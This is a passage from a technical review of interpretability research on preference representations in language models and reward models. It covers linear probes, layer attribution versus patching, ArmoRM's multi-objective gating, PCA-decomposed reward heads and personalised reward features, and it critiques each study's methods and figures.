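Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found similar accuracies when they probed Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 0.6B before any instruction or preference training. Accuracy was 58 to 62% on HH-RLHF, 60 to 63% on UltraFeedback and 75 to 79% on Nectar. AI judges labelled the last two datasets. Galatolo and Beloucif also probed Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, to check that the models hadn't memorised the labels. Its accuracy on Nectar was 78.3%.

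The dataset mattered much more than the model. Length may be part of the reason. Galatolo and Beloucif found that errors on Nectar were associated with differences in length between the two responses, and they suggest training on length-controlled pairs. On the other two datasets, they found errors concentrated in pairs of similar length, where they think the choice is most subjective.

They also asked instruction-tuned models directly which response was better. On HH-RLHF, none of the five models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, matched the human choice more than 51.2% of the time. The models' activations can therefore contain a signal that doesn't show up in their answers. But on Nectar, Gemma 3 4B matched 85.0% of the labels when asked, compared with 78 to 79% for linear probes on the same model. A probe that reads each response separately can miss information that a model computes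 when it compares them.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), Maiya, Liu and colleagues put that comparison into the prompt. They showed both responses to instruction-tuned models of up to 123 billion parameters, asked which was better, and completed the answer once with "1" and once with "2". The probe used the difference between the activations at those two final tokens. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that several people had judged, probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The probes agreed with the majority verdict more often than the models' own answers did.

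Maiya and colleagues then compared probes from six datasets, covering news summaries, short stories and common-sense reasoning, in Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on labels pointed in nearly unrelated directions, while probes built without labels, from the direction along which the differences varied most, were much more alike, with most cosine similarities above 0.7 in absolute value. The probes built without labels also transferred better to other datasets. One built on news summaries picked the right ending for short stories with an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for one trained on labels.

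Every prompt ended with a choice between two options, so the shared direction may represent whether the model endorses the option it has just named, however it reached that verdict. Such a direction would be closer to the model's own choices, which *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also predicts with linear probes, than to a single feature for the quality that the model detects while reading a response. The direction also did not seem necessary for the verdict, since the models' F1 on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03 when Maiya and colleagues nulled it at every layer. They suggest that many other directions may carry the same information, or that a model uses different features to choose an answer and to judge one it has already given.

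### Before and after preference training

Preference training might make the distinction between chosen and rejected responses easier to read. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tested this with six training methods and three models, using 10,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback for each probe. All three models had already had instruction training. Besides PPO and DPO, the methods were SimPO (a version of DPO that needs no reference model), ORPO (which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning), GRPO (reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt) and KTO (which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad). Sinha and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and reported the best one:

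| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Before the added training, the best layer was layer 19 in SmolLM3, layer 11 in Llama and layer 24 in Qwen3. KTO moved the best layer in Llama to 24, so the training may have changed where the signal is clearest as well as how clear it is.

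These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the 60 to 62% that Galatolo and Beloucif got for Llama 3.2 3B on the same dataset. Sinha and colleagues probably had more training data, since Galatolo and Beloucif typically used 500 labelled examples. But Sinha and colleagues also included each difference vector and its negative as separate rows, and they don't report keeping the two together when they divided the data for cross-validation. If they didn't keep them together, their results have the same flaw as Kirin's 84.5%, and the changes after training may partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise pairs.

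Another problem with the KTO result is that some of the gain may come from the probe data. Sinha and colleagues took each method's probe data from the version of UltraFeedback that matched its training, and KTO's version labels responses one at a time instead of in pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models before and after their developers' preference training and found differences of less than three points in either direction.

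Even if the large changes in probe accuracy are real, they don't match changes in the model's behaviour. Llama's average MT-Bench score, graded by an AI judge, went from 6.33 to 6.31 after KTO, although the probe's accuracy rose 11 points. After ORPO the score fell to 2.12, yet the probe still picked the chosen response 78.6% of the time. A model can evidently write much worse responses while its activations still distinguish good ones from bad ones.

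The effect of preference training may also depend on whose preferences the probe targets. PRISM is a dataset of choices by people from many countries, with information about their backgrounds. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the average activations for chosen and rejected PRISM responses were clearly apart in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B but much closer together after instruction and preference training. They conclude that training on mainstream preferences can erase information about other people's preferences. That is plausible, but the averages alone don't show it, because a probe can still separate the responses well after their averages move closer together.

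### How often people agree with each other

No probe can fully predict choices on which people disagree, but the limit on a probe's accuracy isn't the rate at which annotators agree. Galatolo and Beloucif cite agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF and conclude that their probes, at 58 to 62%, are close to the limit.

If two people agree on 63% of pairs, the highest accuracy a probe can reach in predicting a single annotator's choice is between 63% and about 75.5%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If the same share p of people prefer the more popular reply in every pair, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is about 75.5%. A probe that always picked the more popular reply would then match a single annotator's choice about 75.5% of the time. If everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, agreement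 is again 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 63%, but no probe can do better than 63%.

Kirin's nonlinear networks reached 64.9% and 65.6% on this dataset, which suggests the limit is above 63%. The first version of Kirin's paper compared its evaluator with trained reward models that scored 72 to 75%. If those figures come from comparable data, the linear probe's 61.5% is well short of what is possible.

Agreement varies with the material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels, although by the calculation above, the limit for predicting one expert could be as high as 83%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 on law and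 regulation and 0.35 on the arts. A probe may therefore do worse on the arts because people disagree more, even if the model represents quality equally well in both fields.

### What weak readability is compatible with

An accuracy near 61% is equally compatible with a single quality feature and a fixed sum of separate features, since a linear probe returns one vector in either case. A single quality feature may not match the annotators' idea of quality, and the annotators differ among themselves, so even a perfect readout of it would often miss their choices. Neither hypothesis predicts Kirin's 2.3-point nonlinear gain, but the gain doesn't rule them out, because a network might also pick up other information in the activations that helps to predict what annotators chose.

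Weights that change with the prompt would explain both the low linear accuracy and the gain. Suppose that compliance alone determines every choice in a dataset, and that it counts in favour of a reply on 60% of prompts and against it on the other 40%. A linear probe that measures compliance perfectly would be right only 60% of the time, even if the annotators never disagreed. A network that also uses the prompt could be right every time. Kirin's network gained far less than that, so if weights change across HH-RLHF, either the effect on most choices is small or the network failed to learn most of it.

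The probes consistently beat chance, which rules out the strict claim that no linear readout works for these layers. Some qualities, such as the right amount of hedging, could still require a nonlinear readout even if a linear probe picks up others. Kirin's linear probes used activations only from the end of each pass through the layers, so an intermediate layer might represent those qualities more simply.

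## How a reward model arrives at its score

A linear probe estimates a judgment that a language model may never compute, but a reward model does compute a score, by projecting its final activation onto the reward direction w. Because that activation is a running sum of the layers' outputs, a researcher can calculate how much each layer contributes to the score and look for where the model combines the qualities of a response.

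### Dividing the score among the layers

Let e be the starting vector of the last token, and let aₗ and mₗ be the vectors that attention and the MLP add to it in layer l. In a model with 32 layers, the score is

r = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂) + b.

The layers make 64 contributions. For a preference pair, the gap between the two scores can be split in the same way, by subtracting each of the rejected response's contributions from the matching contribution for the chosen response. The constant b cancels, and so does w·e if both responses end with the same marker.

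Llama models divide the final activation by a measure of its size before passing it to the head. The contributions add up exactly only after they are divided by the same amount, so a vector of a given length contributes less to the score when the response's final activation is large.

Nadaf (2026) built a software library, *reward-lens*, around this sum. Its reward lens stops the sum after each layer and projects the running total onto w. Its attribution tool lists the separate terms. Its patching tool replaces one component's output on one response with that component's output on the other, then measures how much the score changes. Nadaf leaves out the rescaling at intermediate layers and reports that this hardly affects where the score gap appears.

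The three tools can give different results for the same computation. Suppose a three-layer reward model is scoring the long answer about Mars. Layer 1 detects the mistake about Phobos and writes it along a direction perpendicular to w. Layer 2 does nothing relevant, and layer 3 turns the mistake into a penalty of two points along w. The lens shows no penalty until layer 3, and attribution assigns all of it to layer 3. But if a researcher patches layer 1 with its output on the short, correct answer, the penalty disappears. Attribution measures only what a component adds to the score directly, while patching also includes the effect of later layers using that component's output. The two should agree for the last layer, because no later layers use its output.

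### One score or nineteen ratings

Nadaf compared two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork") has the standard linear head. Skywork's developers trained it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80,000 preference pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). When it came out, it led RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

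The other model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings before it computes a score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed it this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) because a choice between two responses discards information that ratings contain. A pair rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 become the same kind of example when only the choice is recorded. They collected ratings from eight datasets, some by human annotators and some by GPT-4, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and code readability. Each rating has its own direction wᵢ, and the model predicts it as rᵢ = wᵢ·h, where h is the final activation.

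To combine the ratings, ArmoRM uses a gating network, a small neural network that reads the activation at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights. None of the weights are negative, and they add up to one. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer, and much less when someone asks for help with math. They trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

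Most of the ratings turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so weights that can't be negative would always have favoured long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity rating v from each rating, choosing λᵢ so that the result has no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. The score for a response to prompt x is

r = g₁(x)(r₁ − λ₁v) + … + g₁₉(x)(r₁₉ − λ₁₉v).

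Every term in brackets is a projection of h, so for any one prompt the whole score is also a projection of h, onto one reward direction. That direction changes from prompt to prompt because Wang and colleagues built the third hypothesis, that weights change with the prompt, into ArmoRM's architecture.

The weights can be hard to interpret. The model card, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, gives the example of a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.199, is on code complexity, even though that is not what matters most in a list of synonyms. Verbosity has the next largest weight in magnitude, −0.109, which is negative because of the correction, and instruction following gets 0.079. This can happen when ratings correlate, because many sets of weights then rank responses in nearly the same order, and training does not favor the set that makes sense to people.

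ArmoRM also provides some of the best evidence about ordinary reward models, because Wang and colleagues built it on one. They froze FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model that gives a single score and had not been trained to predict the 19 ratings. The 19 directions are linear probes on its final activation. FsfairX scored 83.6 on RewardBench with its own head, and the same activations gave 89.0 with the new ratings and gating. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the benchmark's difficult chat questions but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on the easy ones.

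The last layer of a single-score reward model must contain information about several qualities in a form that a linear readout can use. If one quality feature were the only relevant information in the final activation, no new readout could have ranked the responses much better than the old head did. The result doesn't show that the weights need to change with the prompt, because Wang and colleagues' comparison includes no version with fixed weights and some of the gain may come from the additional training data.

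### Where the score gap appears

Nadaf ran both models on about 695 pairs from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, the lens gives the first layer at which the gap between the two responses reaches half its final size. The table shows that layer as a fraction of the model's depth, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Quality | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
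|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the score gap between the two responses in a pair reaches half its final size only in the last few layers, whichever quality the pair tests. Nadaf considers this consistent with "a single unified preference mechanism assembled near the output". In ArmoRM, the gap reaches half its final size earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's many objectives.

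Attribution seems to support the contrast. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most for each quality and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of components they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork, so any two lists shared at least nine of their ten components. It was 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, where any two lists shared six to eight.

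There are several reasons to doubt that these results show a unified mechanism in one model and separate mechanisms in the other. The most basic is that ArmoRM's inner layers come from FsfairX, which has a single score. Training on the 19 ratings did not change those layers, so the ratings can't explain how they differ from Skywork's. Running the lens on FsfairX with its own head would show how much of the contrast comes from the axis alone.

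ArmoRM has no fixed reward direction, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 rating directions as the axis. This average ignores the gating and the correction for verbosity, so the lens measured a quantity that differs from the model's score. Nadaf acknowledges that the average is an approximation, but the reported depths depend on it.

Small gaps may also explain why ArmoRM's depths are early and variable. The measure records the *first* time the gap reaches half its final value. If the final gap is 0.02 and the projections fluctuate by 0.01 from layer to layer, an early fluctuation can count as the point where the preference formed. In ArmoRM, the average depth rises with the size of the gap across all four qualities, from 0.64 for correctness, which has the smallest gap, to 0.78 for safety, which has the largest. This pattern does not appear in Skywork. Four qualities are too few to settle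 this, but dropping the pairs with the smallest gaps would be an easy check.

Skywork's uniformly late depth doesn't favour a single quality feature over a fixed sum. The head reads only the final activation, so training only requires the qualities to line up with w by the last layer. A model that represented correctness and warmth separately until layer 30 and then wrote each along w would produce the same curve as one that had merged them. The overlap between components is also inconclusive. The last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every test of either model, but it contains thousands of neurons, and different neurons could handle different qualities.

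Early layers can also carry information about preference before the projection onto the final direction rises. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* studied a language model's own choices and found that probes already predicted its preferences at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the probes' directions kept changing until about layer 26, so projecting the early layers onto the final direction would have missed much of what the early probes found.

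Interventions tend to point to layers earlier than a depth of 0.90. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 41 language models that act as judges and found that the verdict can be changed at a depth of 0.58. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patched a 16-layer preference-tuned language model on a small set of examples and found that the effect was concentrated in layer 8. A LASSO regression on all the layers also picked out only layer 8, but LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and set the others to zero. Neighbouring layers are usually highly correlated, so the regression exaggerates how localised the effect is. Neither result is about reward models with a scalar head, so it would be useful to repeat these interventions on Skywork.

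### What concept directions add

If Skywork merges all qualities into one feature, the directions for different qualities should nearly coincide at its final layer. Nadaf computed a direction for each of the four qualities by averaging difference vectors. The cosine similarities between them were 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. The directions clearly overlap, but the least similar pair in Skywork is still 58 degrees apart. Some overlap would appear even with separate features, because good qualities often occur together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a network with both a single-score head and heads for separate attributes. Its theory assumes that the combined attribute scores rise with the single score.

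Nadaf also tested six narrower concepts. For each, the software takes pairs of texts with more and less of the concept, averages the differences between their activations, and compares the resulting direction with w. In Skywork, the cosine similarities were:

| Concept | Alignment with w | Points gained per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
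| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

These alignments are much larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But confidence and hedging should be close to opposites, so if one raised the score, we would expect the other to lower it. Instead, both align positively with w by nearly the same amount. Their average alignment is 0.253, and half the difference between them is 0.008. Almost all of the alignment therefore comes from something the two directions share, which can't be confidence or hedging. The examples that displayed each concept might have been longer, more fluent or better answers than those without it. The same shared component could account for part of the other four alignments. It would also help explain why Skywork gave lower scores to confident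 and long versions of an answer in Nadaf's behavioural tests, although those tests used only two or three pairs each.

A general quality feature would produce a shared component of this kind, so the confidence and hedging results could be evidence for one. They could equally reflect an accidental difference between the two sets of examples. Testing pairs of equal quality that differ only in tone would distinguish between these explanations.

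The last column of the table comes from adding multiples of each concept direction to the activation and recording the change in score. In Skywork, the change followed a straight line for every concept, which Nadaf calls a strong signal that the agreement concept is locally linear. But the line may be straight because the software works at the final layer by default, where only the rescaling and the linear head remain. Adding α units of *any* vector v there changes the score by α(w·v), apart from the effect of rescaling, so a meaningless vector would also give a nearly straight line.

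The measured slopes fit this explanation. If the head alone produces the effect, each slope should equal the alignment times the same constant, the effective length of w. For the six concepts, slope divided by alignment lies between 2.82 and 2.95, so the experiment adds almost no information beyond the alignments. To find out whether the model uses a concept to reach its score, a researcher would have to add the concept's direction several layers earlier and let the remaining layers process the change.

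ArmoRM's alignments were much weaker, between −0.052 and 0.080, and its slopes were about 1% of Skywork's. Most of the difference in slopes comes from the scale of the scores, because ArmoRM's score gaps are also about a hundredth the size of Skywork's. One unit of the helpfulness direction adds 13% of the average helpfulness gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM. The weak alignments are harder to interpret, since averaging 19 directions can dilute a concept's strong alignment with one of them.

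### Why attribution and patching disagreed

Nadaf's main result is that attribution does not predict the effect of patching. For one pair per quality, Nadaf patched each of the 64 components in turn and compared their ranking by patching effect with their ranking by attribution, where a rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. In Skywork, the correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM, they were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075 respectively, with a mean of −0.027.

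Attribution and patching disagree clearly on the helpfulness pair in Skywork. Attribution assigned 5.60 points to the last MLP, 1.90 to the one before it and 0.91 to the one before that. Patching these late components barely changed the score, while patching the first MLP changed it by 30.31 points.

We would expect part of this from the three-layer example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing an early layer of a language model had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, whereas the last layers had only a direct effect. *Opening LLM Judges* estimates that 82% of the effect was indirect for the bias it studied in AI judges. Early components can greatly affect a reward model's score without writing anything along w.

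Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, in which other paths compensate when one component changes. *The Hydra Effect* found such compensation, strongest at layer 23 of 32, though it restored only part of the output. But compensation happens in later layers, and no layers follow the last MLP, so patching that MLP should change the score by about the difference between its contributions to the two responses.

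A better explanation is how the software handles length. Two responses rarely have the same number of tokens, and the patching tool copies activations only at positions that both sequences have. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. The head uses only that activation, so patching the last MLP at earlier positions can't affect the score. If the chosen response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response, which is also a poor test.

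Length may distort the early layers' results too. The first MLP's output depends heavily on the word at each position, and the two responses have different words at most positions. Swapping the outputs therefore attaches information about one word to another, which never happens in normal use. The effect of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4, so the score may have changed more because the input was garbled than because the response was worse. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats interventions as doses because of a related problem: replacing an activation with zero or an average can push it well outside its normal range. Nadaf's library includes a check for abnormal activations, but the comparison used the ordinary patching tool.

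*Opening LLM Judges* probably gives a better estimate. It found a rank correlation of 0.32 between attribution and causal effect in scalar reward models. An earlier analysis for the same paper had produced about 0.97, but a control with random attention heads showed that figure was an artefact. So attribution gives some information about which components matter causally, but not enough to identify the ones that combine the qualities. Repeating Nadaf's test on many pairs of equal-length responses, always patching the last token, would show whether the negative correlations still appear.

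### Looking for separate qualities in the last activation

A more direct way to test whether a reward model represents qualities separately is to train a probe for each one. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The linear probes use each reward model's final activation to predict the label that people or AI raters gave a response. Each task has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. An easy version uses two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version uses three.

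No model did best on everything, and Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture all six qualities at once. But accuracy on these tasks is hard to interpret because the test sets appear unbalanced. Eleven of the 35 models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and several very different models shared the top verbosity score, 82.2%. One small model scored 54.5% on harmlessness with two labels and 45.5% with three, as it would if its probe had labeled every response harmful in the first test and harmless in the second. The first column below gives the scores a probe could probably get by always choosing the most common label, inferred from repeated scores like these.

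| Quality (easy version) | Commonest label (inferred) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 89.0% | 83.2% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Coherence | 72.6% | 67.0% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
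| Average | 74.4% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 76.6% |

If these rates are right, harmlessness is the only quality on which Skywork's probes do better than always guessing the most common label. A probe can score below that baseline and still have learned something, particularly if the labels were better balanced in training than in the test, so the table doesn't show that the other qualities are missing. One of the strongest models, URM-LLaMA-3-8B, beat the inferred rates by 3.6 points on helpfulness and 2.7 on correctness. A measure that corrects for unbalanced labels, such as AUROC, would be much more informative.

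Even harmlessness might not be a separate feature. A probe on the final activation can use the reward direction w, and if Skywork gives harmful responses low scores, the score alone would predict the label fairly well. Removing the component along w from the activations before training the probes would test this. For now, the stronger evidence that separate information reaches the last layer is that ArmoRM ranks responses better than FsfairX does from the same activations. MRMBench confirms that the two models share these activations, since their scores on its hard version are identical for all six qualities.

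Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy predicts how well a reward model trains a language model. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each one to train the same language model with PPO. For every quality, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's. The correlation was 0.89 for overall quality, compared with 0.78 for the benchmark RM-Bench and 0.34 for the benchmark RewardBench.

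A high correlation across ten reward models that differ mainly in size and amount of data is weaker evidence than it looks that the models rely on the qualities the probes detect. More data probably improves both the probes and the training, whether or not the models rely on those qualities. Still, the low figure for RewardBench suggests that not every sensible measure would have done equally well.

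They also used the probing data to try to estimate which qualities a particular score relies on. Their method groups the activations of labelled examples into clusters and measures how far a new response's activation is from the centre of each. During PPO, ignoring responses far from every centre raised the trained model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while ignoring the same number at random gave 54.3%. The method therefore seems to identify less trustworthy scores, but it can't identify the qualities behind a score, because the distance counts differences in every direction, including those perpendicular to w, which don't affect the score.

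## Splitting preference into components and comparing people

ArmoRM showed that a reward model's final activation contains information that its own score doesn't use, but training ArmoRM required ratings of individual qualities. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover this information from ordinary preference pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on until there are as many components as dimensions.

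Luo and colleagues used a frozen model to compute difference vectors for 550,000 preference pairs, then ran PCA on the vectors. They used each component as a reward head, which scores a response by projecting its activation onto that component. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models. PCA doesn't determine which end of a component is good, so a researcher has to consider both.

Many of their tests use Gemma-2B-RM, a small reward model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions and therefore 2,048 components. For comparison, they trained a single new head on the same pairs. On RewardBench, the first component alone was right 73.5% of the time and the trained head 73.3%. They also used five sets of pairs that each test one criterion:

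| Criterion | Trained head | Best of 100 components | 100 random heads, combined | 100 components, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Narrative quality | 66.2% | 82.5% | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| Average | 71.4% | 73.5% | 84.8% | 90.0% |

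In the third column, each criterion has its own best component, while the average is for the single component that did best overall.

### What the components pick up

Luo and colleagues used the same pairs to choose the best component for each criterion and to measure its accuracy, and some criteria had only about 80 pairs. With so few pairs, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would typically score about 64%. If 100 independent heads were each right 70% of the time, the best would score about 83%, which is as high as the result for narrative quality. The humour result of 96.4%, or about 81 correct answers out of 84, is much too high to explain this way.

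The trained head did no better than chance on user-friendliness, although its input activations contain information about user-friendliness. This fits the evidence from ArmoRM.

A component doesn't necessarily correspond to a single quality. One component was best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best on both narrative quality and creativity. PCA also makes its components perpendicular, so it could not return both (1, 0) for correctness and (0.6, 0.8) for length, even if a model used those directions. The number of components always equals the number of dimensions, so it doesn't indicate how many features there are. Luo and colleagues did not inspect the components by hand to find out what each one responds to.

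The last two columns of the table come from combining heads. For each criterion, Luo and colleagues took five labelled pairs, measured how well each of 100 heads predicted them, and gave the better heads more weight. The combined components averaged 90.0%. But 100 random vectors combined in the same way averaged 84.8%, or 77.1% when drawn from a different distribution. Between 31% and 72% of the improvement over the trained head therefore didn't depend on PCA. Much of it probably came from the five labelled examples, which weren't used for the trained head.

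PCA made more difference when the frozen model was Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned language model with no reward training. The combined components averaged 79.6% on the five criteria, compared with 74.6% for a trained head and 63.0% for random heads. (The text of the paper gives the improvement over the trained head as 26%, but that is the improvement over random heads.)

### Why the main direction of variation need not be preference

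Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that connects preference learning with PCA. They start from the usual training objective for a linear head w, with a penalty that keeps w short:

J(w) = average of log sigmoid(w·z) − λ|w|²

Here z is the difference vector for a pair and λ is a positive number. At the best w, the gradient of J is zero. When w·z is small, 1 − sigmoid(w·z) is approximately 1/2 − (w·z)/4, so the gradient is approximately

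½m − ¼Σw − 2λw,

where m is the average difference vector and Σ is the average of the matrix zzᵀ. If m is zero, the eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components.

The argument assumes that someone has centred the data by subtracting m from every difference vector, so the first term disappears. Luo and colleagues write the coefficient of Σw as an unspecified constant c and set the gradient to zero, which gives

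Σw = (2λ/c)w.

This is an eigenvector equation, and they conclude that the preference direction aligns with an eigenvector under certain conditions. But c is −1/4, so the eigenvalue would have to be −8λ. Σ's eigenvalues measure variance and can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0.

That answer makes sense because centring removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and without that difference this objective gives no reason to prefer any direction to its opposite. Luo and colleagues require w to have length one earlier in the argument, but this doesn't help, because with centred data the same approximation then favours the direction of *least* variance.

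Without centring, the solution is approximately

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. The preference direction now depends on m, and for a given average difference, a direction along which the pairs vary more gets less weight.

Suppose the first coordinate of each difference vector z is correctness and the second is length. The chosen response is always one unit more correct, but it is ten units longer in half the pairs and ten units shorter in the other half, so z is either (1, 10) or (1, −10). Correctness predicts every choice and length doesn't help, yet the first principal component is length. Centring makes this worse because it turns the vectors into (0, 10) and (0, −10), which removes correctness.

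Uncentred PCA wouldn't use people's choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the components would be the same even if every annotator had chosen the other response.

The first component probably did as well as the trained head because Gemma-2B-RM was already a reward model. Training it to separate good responses from bad ones probably made its activations vary most along a direction close to its own score. Testing the first component of a model without reward training would help to check this. Luo and colleagues describe the connection with PCA as approximate, and their accuracy results don't depend on it.

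### Shared features, personal weights

A criterion such as humour can stand in for a person who cares only about humour. Real people presumably care about many qualities to different degrees, so a reward model could compute a shared set of features and give each person their own weights:

score for person h = w_h · φ(prompt, response)

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design at about the same time. Both methods learn the features φ and the weights together from many people's choices. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, which takes far fewer examples than training a new reward model.

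In LoRe, the features are projections of a frozen reward model's final activation onto B learned directions. Each person's score is therefore also a projection of that activation, onto their own reward direction, and these reward directions span at most B dimensions. One dimension would be enough if people differed only in how strongly they held the same preferences.

Barreto and colleagues tested how many features such a model needs when the number of traits behind people's preferences is known. They defined 13 traits of a response, such as its length and how many adverbs it contains, and simulated people by assigning each one a like or dislike for every trait. Their reward model, built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, learned its own features from the simulated choices. With at least 32 learned features, its accuracy on 500 new people hardly depended on how much people disagreed.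 Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt to a new person, and with only ten its accuracy was about 70%. Since the model needed more than twice as many features as there were traits, the number of learned features that works best is a poor estimate of how many qualities people care about.

Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices and then refitted its last layer to ten comparisons from the new person. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. They suggest that features learned without distinguishing between people don't capture how people differ. But the last layer has about 2,000 weights, so ten comparisons may be too few to fit it. LoRe avoids this problem by first using other people's choices to find a small set of useful directions, and it improved accuracy without changing the underlying reward model.

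Bose and colleagues compared personal weights with one shared linear head, using the same activations from a Skywork reward model for both:

| Dataset | People | Comparisons per new person | One shared score | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,286 participants | About 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 40 annotators | 50 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 2,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
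| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 2,000 simulated users | 9 | 93.2% | 96.0% |

These accuracies are averages over both new people and people whose choices helped train the features. Bose and colleagues chose B separately by cross-validation, from values between 2 and 50, but they don't report which values they chose. Their results show that using more than one direction helps, but not how many directions people need.

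The very diverse users in PersonalLLM are a useful benchmark because each roughly follows one of ten reward models. A single shared score still predicted their choices correctly 86.4% of the time. Much of this agreement probably comes from the test, which has users choose between their highest- and lowest-scored responses to a prompt. Reward models trained on similar data may also agree more than people do.

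On the Reddit data, the advantage of personal weights over a shared score shrank with more training data. Personal weights led by 5.6 points when the features were trained on 100 comparisons from each person, and by 2.8 points with 150, mainly because the shared score had improved. Part of the first gap evidently came from too little data for the shared score rather than from differences between people.

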